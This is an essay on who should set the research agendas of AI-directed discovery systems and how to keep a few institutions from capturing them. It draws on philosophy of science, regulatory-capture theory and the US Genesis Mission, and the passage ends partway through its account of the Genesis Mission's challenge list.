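# Who Sets the Research Priorities of AI-Directed Discovery Systems, and How to Prevent Capture by a Few Institutions

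## What gets decided when a discovery system is given its goals

An AI-directed discovery system carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, choosing experiments and interpreting results, towards a goal that people give it or that it proposes. Biologists, chemists, physicists and materials scientists already work with such systems. No funder, laboratory or company can pursue every question, so each has a research agenda, which is the set of questions that receive money, computing, laboratory time and attention, and their order of priority. Ministries, foundations, firms and scientists argued over research agendas long before AI. Discovery systems make these choices more consequential because a short instruction can now start hundreds of experiments, and a small number of organisations own much of the machinery.

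*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) divides the work of a discovery system into four stages. The system observes a field and forms a hypothesis, plans and runs experiments, analyses the data, then checks the result and revises the hypothesis, often repeating these stages several times.

A project from October 2026 shows the loop in practice. Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, and to a robotic laboratory. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch article, the teams asked for a new reaction that would run in a single container. Within three days the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule to join two common building blocks. Maria worked out conditions for 384 experiments, chemists adjusted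 the plan, and the robots ran it, but the reaction failed. The chemists then found that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible. One experiment had left out the problem ingredient and worked, so the chemists and the system based a second series on it, and 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the final round, six of seven single-container reactions worked.

Two second-hand accounts disagree about who chose the goal, the fact that matters most for the research agenda. UA.News credits the system with the idea of removing the nitrogen atom, while РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, a Ukrainian news report that cites Molecule.one, says the researchers set that task at the start. On either account, people had already decided that the month would go to finding a new reaction.

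### Carrying out a goal and choosing one

Wei and colleagues grade systems by how much they do alone. At Level 2, a system pursues a goal that a person has set and then hands back control. At Level 3, it forms and tests its own hypotheses, while people set only the broad direction. Wei and colleagues place three well-known systems at Level 3: Google's AI co-scientist; the Virtual Lab, which designed small antibody fragments; and Robin, which proposed a new use for an existing drug.

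*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for linking automated laboratories, examined the results of the same three systems and found that people had selected the problem every time. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that researchers specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success in the examples it reviews. The two readings are compatible if we distinguish hypotheses from goals. A system can work out which drug might treat a disease after a person has chosen the disease. That choice sets the target outcome, the result the research is meant to produce.

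Some systems do identify research questions themselves. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to a robot scientist called Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the laboratory can identify biological questions, recommend experiments and evaluate them, within the biology of brewer's yeast.

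Ko Fujimura, a researcher at Otsuma Women's University in Tokyo, gave the AI more freedom. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the area, choosing the question, and choosing which outputs to report. A person made only the first, setting the area in a sentence or two. An AI agent then wrote candidate questions and picked one, and Fujimura reported every run. Five runs produced 77 candidate questions across nine fields.

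The 13 development runs before them are more telling. In the last two runs whose instructions named computer science as the field, the agent wrote 30 candidate questions, most of them about computer systems and none about a societal problem. Fujimura then dropped the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could illuminate. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems, and the topic of the chosen study changed from software caches to PFAS, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions changed too, and Fujimura presents these as observations, not controlled comparisons. Even so, whoever writes one sentence of the instructions can set the agenda for an agent that writes all its own questions.

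### Five points at which a question can drop out

Suppose a country sets up an AI-directed programme on lung disease, and its staff collect 10,000 possible questions from doctors, patients, published papers and the AI system itself. One question is whether any cheap, off-patent drug slows lung scarring in silicosis, a disease stonecutters get from breathing dust.

A ministry first writes a list of missions, which narrows the questions to 2,000. If the list names asthma and lung cancer but no occupational disease, the silicosis question is excluded along with 7,999 others, and nobody later in the process will notice it is missing. The officials who draft the list, and anyone they consult, have this power to exclude questions. The United States government wrote such a list for the Genesis Mission, its national programme for AI in science.

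Limits on money and computing then cut the list from 2,000 questions to 200. A finance committee, the owner of a dataset, or a company that sets prices and quotas for renting the model, processors or robots can remove a question at this stage. Bisht and colleagues point out that machine learning favours problems with plenty of data in a convenient format, and there may be few scans of stone-cutters. Resource limits can also influence which questions the system proposes. In one of Fujimura's runs, 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, apparently because the instructions had placed similar limits on the run.

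Next comes the objective function, the score that a system tries to maximise and uses to rank candidates or actions. It leaves all 200 questions on the list but largely determines which ones will rank too low to be chosen. Suppose the programme marks each question from 0 to 10 on chance of success, health gain and revenue. Silicosis gets 6, 9 and 1, and a question about a new asthma molecule gets 6, 4 and 9. With weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, silicosis scores 7.8 and asthma 4.8. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, silicosis falls to 4.6 and asthma rises to 6.8. If a question needs about 6 to make the top 20, whoever set the weights has chosen between the two, perhaps without reading either.

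Real scores involve the same kind of choice. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes for batteries, where a system can search for high conductivity or for ease of manufacture, depending on which goal its users choose.

Some newer systems revise their own objectives. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAGA, which the team used to design antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. The initial objectives were high potency, low toxicity and a ban on known chemical skeletons. A version with fixed objectives favored predicted potency so heavily that its molecules looked less like usable drugs. The full system detected the problem and added further objectives, such as metabolic stability. Scientists can help with both the analysis and the new objectives, comment on the analysis alone, or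 leave both to the system. Even revised objectives are a rough proxy for what people want. Of the 28 top candidates the team made in the laboratory, four strongly inhibited the bacterium when combined with a compound that opens its outer membrane, and one of those four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its active dose.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a compact way to see what such a system controls. Let x be a candidate, λ the current scoring criterion, Ψ(x, λ) the score that guides the search, and Φ(λ, x) an outside evaluation, such as an experiment or a broader goal. In simplified form:

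- inner loop: x\*(λ) = the x that maximises Ψ(x, λ)
- outer loop: λ\* = the λ that maximises Φ(λ, x\*(λ))

The system can rewrite λ repeatedly, but Φ has to come from outside the system. In SAGA's case, it came from people who wanted an antibiotic. The SAGA paper warns that a system that revises its own criteria is harder to audit, which makes it harder to find out later why a question was dropped.

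Ranking now cuts the programme's list from 200 questions to 20. The score largely determines which questions remain, but somebody also chooses the cut-off, the model that does the scoring and the rule for overruling it. Fujimura's agent scores its candidates on seven axes, then selects on the total of five: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The first three ideas that come to mind can get at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. This limit is a sensible defence against dull papers, but it would probably also eliminate a plain, useful question about old drugs and silicosis.

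*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which an automated robotics project sends every decision about direction to a software oracle that holds one researcher's taste. Its designers had a reason: without outside direction, such loops tend to settle into small refinements of the current best design. The price is that one person's preferences govern the whole line of work. (How far scientists follow a machine's ranking is a separate matter, and it depends on how the ranking reaches them.)

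The programme runs 20 studies and publishes or follows up five. The director, a company lawyer or a partner with a rival product can stop a result at this last stage. Fujimura notes that the developers of The AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes machine-learning papers, chose its most promising output to submit to a workshop. Such selection is ordinary in science, but unless somebody keeps a record, outsiders who see the five results won't know about the other 15, or about the 8,000 questions rejected at the first cut.

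### When steering becomes capture

Someone has to make all these choices, so the fact that a person or firm shaped an agenda is only weak evidence of capture. Agenda capture occurs when a narrow group's actions lastingly divert a research agenda from the interests it is meant to serve towards those of the group.

Ordinary influence can look like capture. If stone-cutters lobby the ministry and persuade it that it overlooked them, they have changed the agenda, quite possibly bringing it closer to its proper purpose. Honest error also differs from capture. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recount how a celebrated materials-discovery result needed a published correction because its "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform but not to science. Such an error misdirects attention, but the correction alone is not evidence that anyone intended to do so.

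Bias in data can narrow a research agenda even when no institution has captured it. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. AI adoption also shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%, because researchers moved toward topics with available data.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss faced the same muddle in the study of government regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated or consistent direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

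1. an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest
3. evidence that the special interest acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Evidence that an industry benefited from a regulator's decisions, or had a motive to influence them, does not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad regulator would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the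 same book, adds that decisions matching an industry's wishes may reflect legitimate representation, or a real overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

The test applies to research agendas with modest changes, partly because Carpenter and Moss allow "interest" to replace "industry" in their definition. The account of the public interest becomes a statement of whom the agenda should serve, based for instance on a law, a charter or the burden of disease, though who is entitled to write that statement has long been disputed. The shift becomes a change in which questions remain after a particular cut. The third part of the test stays the same.

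Suppose the lung programme's charter ranks diseases by the harm they do, but the system's weights are changed to include revenue, and silicosis drops out of the top 20 along with other questions about cheap drugs. The case for capture is strong if the minutes show that a company with an asthma patent demanded the revenue term and threatened to withdraw its processors, and if the new weights stay in force year after year. If an engineer copied the weights from an old commercial project, the change was a mistake, not capture, even though the company gained just as much.

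Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains on balance from the captured regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. A programme that neglects silicosis but finds a good asthma drug would be weakly captured at most.

They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are the more common error. That judgement may apply less well to discovery systems, because the party under suspicion often holds the evidence for the third part of the test. A regulator leaves a record of hearings, dockets and published rules, whereas a company keeps its system's prompts, weights and discarded candidates on its own servers.

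### Who builds the systems in 2026

Universities still build many discovery systems. Eve is at Chalmers, and a group from more than a dozen institutions, most of them academic, built SAGA and released the code for anyone to use. Governments have also entered the field. But the largest change that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues record is that industry has become a primary actor, building robotic laboratories faster than public programmes can. Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for what it calls "AI science factories", and Periodic Labs raised a seed round of $300 million to search for materials. The large cloud and chip companies sell research platforms and scientific models of their own. Several of the best-funded efforts had published little peer-reviewed validation by July 2026, so their claims deserve some caution, though their budgets are not in doubt.

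Counting laboratories understates the concentration, because many of them rent the same few models. Fujimura ran all local computation on one laptop, but the agents that wrote, criticised and reviewed the papers all ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The choice of supplier can affect the questions. In a late development run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 14 of 15 candidates used Japanese institutions and data, while none did in the runs with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged in meaning. A few suppliers could therefore narrow the questions of many laboratories without anyone intending it, and a supplier that wanted to steer research could influence many laboratories at once.

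In *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, Catherine Aiken, Steph Batalis and Greg Tananbaum warned that uneven access to AI tools could further concentrate power among a small set of well-resourced researchers. They also noted that some of the important conversations about AI in science take place in company conference rooms. This is a pressing concern because one firm can control several of the five points at once. If the company in the lung programme owns the model, rents out the processors, supplies the default score and controls publication, it chooses the five questions from the ministry's 2,000.

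## Arguments over who has the right to choose

To show that a narrow group has captured a research agenda, a critic must first say whom the agenda should serve, and people have argued for decades about who has the right to decide that. The argument is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have reason to accept it because of who made it, how they made it or what it achieves. If the imaginary lung programme drops silicosis, somebody owes the stone-cutters a better reason than that the system ranked them 21st. Scientists, elected governments, the affected public and the owners of the machinery all claim the right to choose. More recently, some people have argued that AI should have it.

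### Scientists

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi compared research to a team racing to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle. If an organiser divides the pieces among helpers who work alone, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. When the helpers work in sight of one another, each piece they place shows the others where to try next. If a manager directed every move, the team could do no better than the manager alone.

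Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought no central office could gather the knowledge needed to choose research problems well, because it is spread across thousands of people and changes with every publication. In his account, each scientist knows a small area well, reads the results that others publish nearby, and picks the next problem from there. Polanyi compared this to a market, where prices let buyers and sellers adjust to one another without a planner.

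He also thought that people could not choose research by its benefits because they cannot foresee them. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and could not name any technical use for the theory of relativity, which was then forty years old.

Polanyi's main evidence against central planning is weaker. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, with almost no effect that he could see. He took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. But this was a single exercise by an adviser with no money to distribute, and Polanyi had lobbied against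 it from the start.

Under Polanyi's system, scientific opinion guides grants by three standards: plausibility, scientific value and originality. A trial of old drugs for silicosis is plausible, but it would surprise few scientists and change little theory, so reviewers could rank it last in good faith. Polanyi accepted such results, and called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical". He also left out of his argument the work of industrial and government laboratories, where many discovery systems now operate. His argument is therefore strongest for curiosity-driven research and much weaker for a programme that exists to treat lung disease.

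AI changes the argument in two ways. A system that reads every paper weakens the claim that no centre can know enough, although Polanyi thought that much scientific skill passes from master to apprentice and is never written down. But his jigsaw analogy also requires helpers who think independently and see one another's moves. Shared models already threaten that independence, and Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI reviewers could reduce it further by rewarding grant proposals for resembling past work. A company that keeps its results private prevents the other helpers from seeing its moves. Polanyi wrote mainly against state planners, but on these points his reasoning applies equally to a dominant supplier. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence seriously but argues for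 more moderate conclusions.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, wanted something different from Polanyi, though the two are often grouped together. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) proposed a public agency to fund basic research while leaving universities and institutes in control of its methods, scope and staff. Carnegie Science, the research institution Bush also led, describes the model as public funding, independent execution and merit-based review. Yet Bush wanted the agency to be "fully responsible to the President and through him to the Congress", so that elected officials would answer for the programme as a whole while scientists chose the problems.

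### Elected governments

Congress passed a bill for such an agency in 1947, but President Harry Truman vetoed it. Under the bill, he would have appointed 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would have chosen nine of themselves as an executive committee, which would normally have appointed the director. In his veto message, Truman objected that this put national policy and large public funds in the hands of "essentially private citizens" whom he could not effectively hold responsible (Truman Library, 1947). He also objected that most members would work for institutions eligible for the grants, which would invite suspicion of favouritism even if they were honest. He wanted full-time officials to make the decisions with advice from scientists.

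Senator Harley Kilgore and his allies pressed for a director appointed by the President, so that the agency's goals would come from democratic political will, according to JSTOR Daily. Bush himself told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be fully responsible to the people. The two camps disagreed mainly about how directly scientists should answer to voters. In 1950 Congress passed a revised bill creating the National Science Foundation, and Truman said in a statement that it had met his objections (Truman Library, 1950).

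Truman's argument is clearly strong where taxpayers fund a discovery system, because voters can remove a government that wastes their money but not a panel of professors. His point about conflicts of interest also applies to a panel whose members work for companies that sell AI models to the programme they advise.

But elections are an imprecise way to choose research questions. People vote on taxes, war and hospitals, and very few will ever vote on how much weight a lung programme gives to health gain, so in practice officials decide. A government also answers only to its own voters. Ross King, whose laboratory designed the robot scientists Adam and Eve, warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that state-controlled systems may put national power, security or industrial competitiveness first. Polanyi pointed to the Soviet Union, which had stopped research in genetics for 25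 years. That government did not face free elections, so the example is better evidence against unchecked state power than against democratic control. Truman's argument about public money also does not obviously give officials the right to direct how a company spends its own money.

### The affected public

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, proposed a more demanding standard in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Science is well ordered, in his term, when its priorities match what informed representatives of all affected people would agree on after deliberation. He imagined the deliberation roughly as follows:

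1. Representatives of society's different viewpoints start with their own wishes for what research should achieve.
2. Scientists explain which lines of work are open and what they might lead to. The representatives also explain their needs to one another, and everyone revises their wishes.
3. The representatives rank the outcomes they want, by consensus if possible and by vote if not.
4. Experts estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes. Disinterested arbitrators help where the experts disagree.
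5. The representatives settle a budget, choose a research agenda and set moral limits on how scientists may pursue it.
6. When results arrive, the same kind of deliberation settles how society should use them.

A simplified example shows who controls what. Suppose the representatives value a treatment for silicosis at 9 and a new asthma drug at 4. Experts give the silicosis project a 30% chance of success and the asthma project 50%. Multiplying value by chance gives silicosis 2.7 and asthma 2.0, so silicosis comes first. If the experts lower their estimate for silicosis to 20%, its score falls to 1.8 and asthma wins, although nobody's values have changed. The public chooses the ends, but the experts can still decide the result. (Polanyi would doubt that anyone can supply such percentages for basic research at all.)

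Kitcher accepted the most obvious objection, that nobody could hold this discussion for every research budget. In his account, institutions are well ordered if they reach the results that the discussion would have reached, by whatever route. This answers the objection but makes the ideal hard to apply, because nobody can compare a real agenda with the outcome of a discussion that never took place. The ideal can still expose gross failures. If a lung programme ignores every disease of manual workers, it's hard to believe that a well-informed group including manual workers would have agreed to it.

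Another worry is that public control would favour the uninformed. Kitcher shared this worry and rejected a system in which majorities vote on research without learning about it first. The second step is meant to prevent this by teaching the representatives, but it gives influence to whoever teaches them. If an AI system writes the briefings, the company that trained it shares that influence, and a slanted summary could sway the representatives without any of them noticing.

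Kitcher also had to decide who counts as the public. In 2001 he wrote mostly about deliberation within one society, and in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) he widened the deliberation to include every human point of view. If only citizens of the country that pays take part, stone-cutters elsewhere have no say, even though they may make up most of the people with silicosis. If everyone takes part, taxpayers lose their special claim, and no existing body can speak for the whole world, let alone for people not yet born. Priority-setting exercises in Britain and the Netherlands have involved much smaller groups, mainly patients, carers and clinicians.

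### Owners

A company that builds a discovery system can make a simpler claim, that it owns the system. It loses money if a question leads nowhere, so it has good reason to choose carefully. A question that one owner rejects may also appeal to a rival, so no committee can close off a whole line of research. To encourage industrial research, Bush recommended that the government clarify tax rules and strengthen the patent system.

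The argument fails when the benefits of research go to people who can't pay the owner or don't have to. Suppose a trial of an old silicosis drug would cost $20 million and prevent $500 million worth of harm to patients. Because any manufacturer may sell the drug, the company that ran the trial might earn back only $5 million. No sensible owner would run it, however many competitors there were. King likewise warns that privately controlled systems may favour profitable products over neglected diseases, environmental protection or fundamental knowledge.

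Competition is also limited because many laboratories rent their models from the same few suppliers. King raises the further danger that a wealthy organisation could use a capable system to generate and screen enormous numbers of molecules, then patent a whole region of chemistry. Its choice of questions would then restrict everyone else's. Owners also rarely pay the full cost of their research, which draws on published papers, university-trained scientists and sometimes patients' records. An owner has a strong claim to decide how to spend its own money, but that claim doesn't extend to setting the agenda for everyone who depends on its models or must work around its patents.

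### An AI that knows our values

One argument for letting AI choose is that scientists and funders already pick most questions with little input from the people affected. The deliberation Kitcher proposes is impractical to hold, but a sufficiently good AI could estimate its outcome in an afternoon and take account of millions of people, including those who never attend meetings. Adding human judgement might make the choice worse. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were most common in decision-making tasks, and involving people often reduced performance when the AI was already better than they were.

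Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept most of this but reject the conclusion. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni on philosophy, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They ask what people would lose by handing science over to AI.

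Their answer starts from an account of what science is for. One indispensable aim, they argue, is lasting human understanding of the world, shared across a community and pursued for human ends. Such understanding is valuable in itself, and it lets people notice and correct failures, including failures of AI. It also makes self-government possible, because a society that can't understand what it is doing can't contest it either. From this they derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

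- Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
- Human direction: accountable humans must keep the judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends.

The direction requirement divides authority between two groups. Stakeholders, by which Heidari and Mohseni mean human institutions and the communities that research affects, decide the goals, priorities and uses of research. Researchers decide the scientific process, including hypotheses, methods and interpretation. In the lung programme, patients, funders and the ministry would decide whether to study silicosis, and lung specialists would decide which drug to test and how. Some decisions, such as how much evidence doctors should demand before prescribing the drug, depend partly on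 statistics and partly on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong, so the two groups may need to make them together.

AI may still propose questions. Nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that the AI had already ranked first, so Heidari and Mohseni set requirements that a colleague can check. A named person must answer for each question, endorse it for reasons they can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. Their own paper followed a similar procedure. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without AI, but she discloses that the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Anthropic's Claude, which she adopted with minor changes.

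### Does the election analogy hold?

Heidari and Mohseni address the hardest version of the objection, in which an AI understands human values perfectly, by comparing the choice of research priorities to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. They argue that research priorities get their authority in the same way. People form their values partly by arguing about them, so an AI that skipped the argument would bypass that process even if it reached the right answer.

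Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher in support, but the 2001 version of his ideal requires only that an institution match what informed representatives would have agreed on, without having to hold the discussion. An AI that could predict the agreement perfectly would appear to meet this requirement. To rule it out, Heidari and Mohseni need the further claim that real people must take part in a real process.

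Research has few such processes. In an election, every adult citizen can vote, the count binds the loser, and voters get another chance in a few years. A funding panel or a company's research director usually offers none of these. An AI that replaced the panel would replace a small group of people whom the public never chose, so the stone-cutters would not lose a vote. Heidari and Mohseni accept that current practice falls short, and reply that this is a reason to include more people. That seems right as advice, but it doesn't justify the existing panel, which lacks the authority an election would give it.

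The analogy fits some institutions better than others. A public research council spends money that a legislature approved and works under a law that the legislature can change, so its decisions have some democratic authority, though it is indirect. A company's decisions have much less. If the choice is between an unelected panel and an accurate AI, the analogy gives authority to neither. The panel's advantage has to be that journalists can question its members, a minister or court may be able to overrule them, and they can judge the AI's proposals independently.

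That independence matters because nobody can assume that an AI has identified our values correctly. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, an account of a seminar, recalls Karl Popper's thought experiment about a machine built to discover patterns. Its builder must first give it a framework for what counts as relevant or interesting, and so has already interpreted the world for it. The same holds for a machine that discovers preferences. Its makers must decide whose wishes it collects, how it weighs a strong wish against a common one, and what it does when people contradict themselves, so a choice attributed to the AI may in fact be its owner's.

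The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed don't settle who has the right to choose research priorities either. A study can show that people made an AI's decisions worse only if it has a standard for judging those decisions, and disputes over research priorities are usually about what that standard should be.

### The charge that human direction costs lives

If an AI working alone could find a cure years sooner, any rule that slows it down means more people die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what science counts as understood, and doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment that works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and still use lithium that way. A drug that passes its trials can go to patients while researchers work out why it works. They add that deploying things nobody understands also does harm,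 because people lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. In the extreme, they argue, human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems people rely on. They concede that there is still a tradeoff, since money spent explaining a working drug can't also be spent on finding a new one.

They also concede that speed may sometimes matter more than understanding. For those cases they propose an urgent-need track, which lets researchers suspend the understanding requirement and hand over even the investigation and interpretation to AI. It has four conditions:

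1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The stakeholders, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
3. Those responsible disclose it.
4. The results get priority in later work to understand them.

Polanyi also made an exception for emergencies, but he relied on scientists to volunteer, whereas Heidari and Mohseni want the decision made in public. However, a democratic process takes time, which is short in an emergency. They also set no threshold for "exceptional" stakes, so a company racing a rival might often decide that its situation qualifies.

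The human direction requirement still applies on the urgent track, and the examples of anaesthesia and lithium don't help here. Suppose an AI's research agenda would save 10,000 lives and the agenda that people prefer would save 8,000. Choosing the second agenda means 2,000 more people die, whether or not anyone understands the drugs. Heidari and Mohseni can narrow this gap, because people remain free to adopt the AI's agenda for reasons they can state. The extra deaths occur only when people reject a better proposal or take too long to consider it.

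For that remainder, the defence of human direction rests on self-government and the need for an independent check. The need for a check is the more persuasive argument at present, because nobody could know that the AI's agenda would save 10,000 lives without a way to test the claim that didn't depend on the AI. If people could one day confirm such figures reliably, the defence would rest almost entirely on self-government. Readers who think results make a decision acceptable will probably not think self-government justifies losing those lives.

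### A procedure for people who disagree

These arguments may never be settled, but the lung programme needs an agenda by spring. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. American health insurers had to refuse some treatments while patients and doctors disagreed about what was fair. Daniels and Sabin proposed accountability for reasonableness, under which a decision is fair if the reasons for it are public and relevant, people can appeal it, and someone enforces these conditions. Someone who dislikes the outcome should still be able to see that the decision-maker treated them reasonably.

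Take the director's decision to add revenue to the lung programme's scoring weights, which pushed silicosis out of the top 20.

To make the reasons public, the director would have to publish the old and new weights, the reason for the change and the questions dropped as a result. An explanation written by the AI wouldn't be enough. King warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that don't reflect the real basis of their conclusions, so outsiders would also need to see the scores.

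The reasons must also be relevant, meaning that fair-minded people who want to cooperate could accept them as bearing on the decision. "Revenue will pay for five more years of lung research" could meet this test, even among stone-cutters who think it mistaken, but "Our cloud supplier asked for it" could not.

An appeal would let a silicosis clinic challenge the result with new evidence, such as a survey showing that the disease is three times as common as the programme assumed. Someone with the power to change the weights or restore the question would have to consider the evidence and reply to the clinic.

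Enforcement means someone makes sure the director does all this. The ministry might withhold the next block of computing time until an auditor confirms that the programme has published its weights and answered its appeals. A company that runs the system with its own money might not face an auditor unless a law, contract or funder required one.

Any of the rival claimants, whether a panel of scientists, a minister, a citizens' assembly or a company, could follow the procedure, and all would have to give reasons to the people they disappoint. Its weakness is that it leaves open who should sit on the panel that judges which reasons are relevant. A programme could meet all four conditions and still choose asthma every year, publishing an explanation each time. But the explanations would at least give critics a record, which anyone would need to tell capture from honest disagreement.

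### King's safeguards

King reaches a firm view on who should choose. An AI scientist may pursue an objective efficiently, he writes, but choosing the objective is "a political and ethical decision" that it shouldn't make alone. He wants affected communities to take part, especially when research puts them at risk or uses their data, environment or biological resources. He lists seven ways to arrange this, and the arguments above support them to different degrees:

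- Public consultation follows from Kitcher's second step, in which people explain their needs to one another. It is a thin version of it, because officials can consult the public and then ignore the answers.
- Community representation has the support of Kitcher and of Heidari and Mohseni, who give affected communities a share of authority over goals.
- Research-ethics review corresponds to the moral limits that Kitcher's representatives set on how scientists may work.
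- Patient and participant involvement also fits Kitcher. Polanyi's argument supports it too, perhaps against his wishes, since patients hold dispersed knowledge about living with a disease that no central office has.
- Transparent priority setting meets Daniels and Sabin's demand for public reasons, and voters need it before they can hold a government responsible in the way Truman wanted.
- Benefit-sharing agreements belong to Kitcher's last step, deciding how to use results. The owners' argument supports them as well: if paying for research earns a say in it, so should contributing the data or samples that it depends on.
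- Opportunities to challenge or appeal research decisions come straight from accountability for reasonableness, and they also serve Heidari and Mohseni's wish to keep decisions open to contest.

Nothing on the list covers enforcement. King supplies part of it elsewhere by asking institutions to name in advance who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system and who investigates failures. He also wants funders to protect curiosity-driven work and neglected problems alongside strategic missions, which would satisfy both Polanyi and the stone-cutters.

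Another of King's proposals shows how hard it is to keep people in control of objectives. He expects thousands of AI scientists to work at once, and suggests "virtual research councils", software that would allocate computing, laboratory time, samples and attention. People would still formally set the objectives. But in the lung programme, such a council could give the silicosis question no laboratory time for years without changing the ministry's list.

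## The Genesis Mission: a government writes the list

In the imaginary lung programme, a ministry's list of missions excluded 8,000 of 10,000 questions before anyone else had a say. The United States now has a real list like this. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) and assigned it to the Department of Energy. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the country's nuclear weapons complex, so its list was always likely to differ from a health ministry's.

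The mission consists of a list of national challenges and a shared research system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to connect supercomputers, federal datasets, scientific AI models and robotic laboratories so that AI agents can test hypotheses and automate research. Participating agencies must use it for research that serves the challenges, as far as their legal duties and budgets allow. Whoever writes the list therefore has a large say in what the government's discovery systems work on.

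### Who writes it

Trump's order set out a short procedure:

1. Within 60 days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had to send the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at least 20 challenges of national importance that he thought the mission could help to solve. They had to span the administration's priority fields, including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.
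2. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies on a longer one, which could include challenges they proposed.
3. Every year after that, Wright reviews and updates the list in consultation with Kratsios and the agencies. He has to consider progress, emerging national needs and the administration's own research priorities.

Wright has more direct control. He sets priorities within his department, runs the platform and writes the first draft of the list, while Kratsios provides general leadership and guidance to keep the mission in line with national objectives. Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science, leads the mission under Wright. In the order, Trump included universities and companies as partners in the work but did not require officials at any step to ask them or the public what belonged on the list.

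The Department of Energy published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. It says in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) that it chose each one for its potential to bring Americans measurable benefits and to speed up progress through the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships with companies. Gil had described a more technical criterion a few days earlier at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he said a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it as the model and its training data grow. He added that some problems lack the right data.

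The Department of Energy's full list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, has a page for each challenge, including a paragraph headed "Justification". In most of these paragraphs, the department argues that it has the right laboratories, data and computers for the job. Checking this before spending money is sensible, but it favours questions on which the department has collected data for decades.

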